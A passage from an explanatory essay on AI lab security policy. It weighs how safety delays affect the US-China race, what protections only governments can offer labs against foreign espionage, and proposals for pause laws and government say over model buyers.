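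But this calculation assumes that the whole country waits. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, the American lead barely changes, but Anthropic loses ground to OpenAI. The delay also allowed work on alignment, which is valuable even if nobody tries to steal the model.

Other writers think people exaggerate how much caution hurts the United States in the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that because the United States has far more computing power, safety rules have so small an effect that even its direction is uncertain. Anthropic has also written that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) goes further, arguing that the contest isn't really a race and isn't worth running.

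The argument that the burden is small is convincing for testing and reporting rules, but less so for SL5, which would change where researchers work and whom they can talk to. A rule that bound every lab in a country would at least keep careful labs from being at a disadvantage to others there. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with such domestic regulation, before any international agreement. Foreign labs would still be free to carry on, so the rule would have to be light enough, or the country's lead large enough, for the country to stay ahead.

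### What only governments can supply

A lab can buy guards, chips and software, but it depends on intelligence agencies to learn that a foreign service has just made it a top target. These agencies can sometimes warn the lab early enough for it to start building defenses before an attack. Governments can also check job applicants against secret records, watch suspected spies, arrest them, and punish the foreign state that sent them. These powers raise d, the expected penalty in the decision model, which a lab can do little to raise for a state.

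Today the American government mostly issues public warnings, such as September's advisory on copying, and conducts criminal investigations, such as the one into OpenAI's conference-room recorder. It has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, recommends steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Evaluators could notice poor security, but labs can't learn from an accord who is about to attack them.

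Defence contractors already get more help, on strict terms. The US government vets their staff for classified work. In return, it inspects their sites, limits foreign control of the company, and requires them to report suspicious contacts. It normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so a lab that accepted the same terms could no longer put many of its researchers on its most sensitive projects.

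A government might also want the power to halt AI development. Amodei favours a law that would block the training or use of models above certain thresholds until their safety and security caught up. He prefers this to limiting computing power because it rewards labs for building safeguards, and he suggests that a federal AI standards centre could decide when a pause is justified. Anthropic's draft bill, leaked weeks earlier, was much narrower, according to Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Weak protection of model weights would rarely meet that test, because nobody can show that harm is imminent before a thief has used the model.

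Officials could also ask for early access to a lab's models, or a say in who may buy them. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, which suggests that officials would use their say over buyers. A lab that accepted these terms would have better protection, but foreign customers might trust it less. Rival states might see it as an arm of the American government, which would give them another reason to sabotage it.
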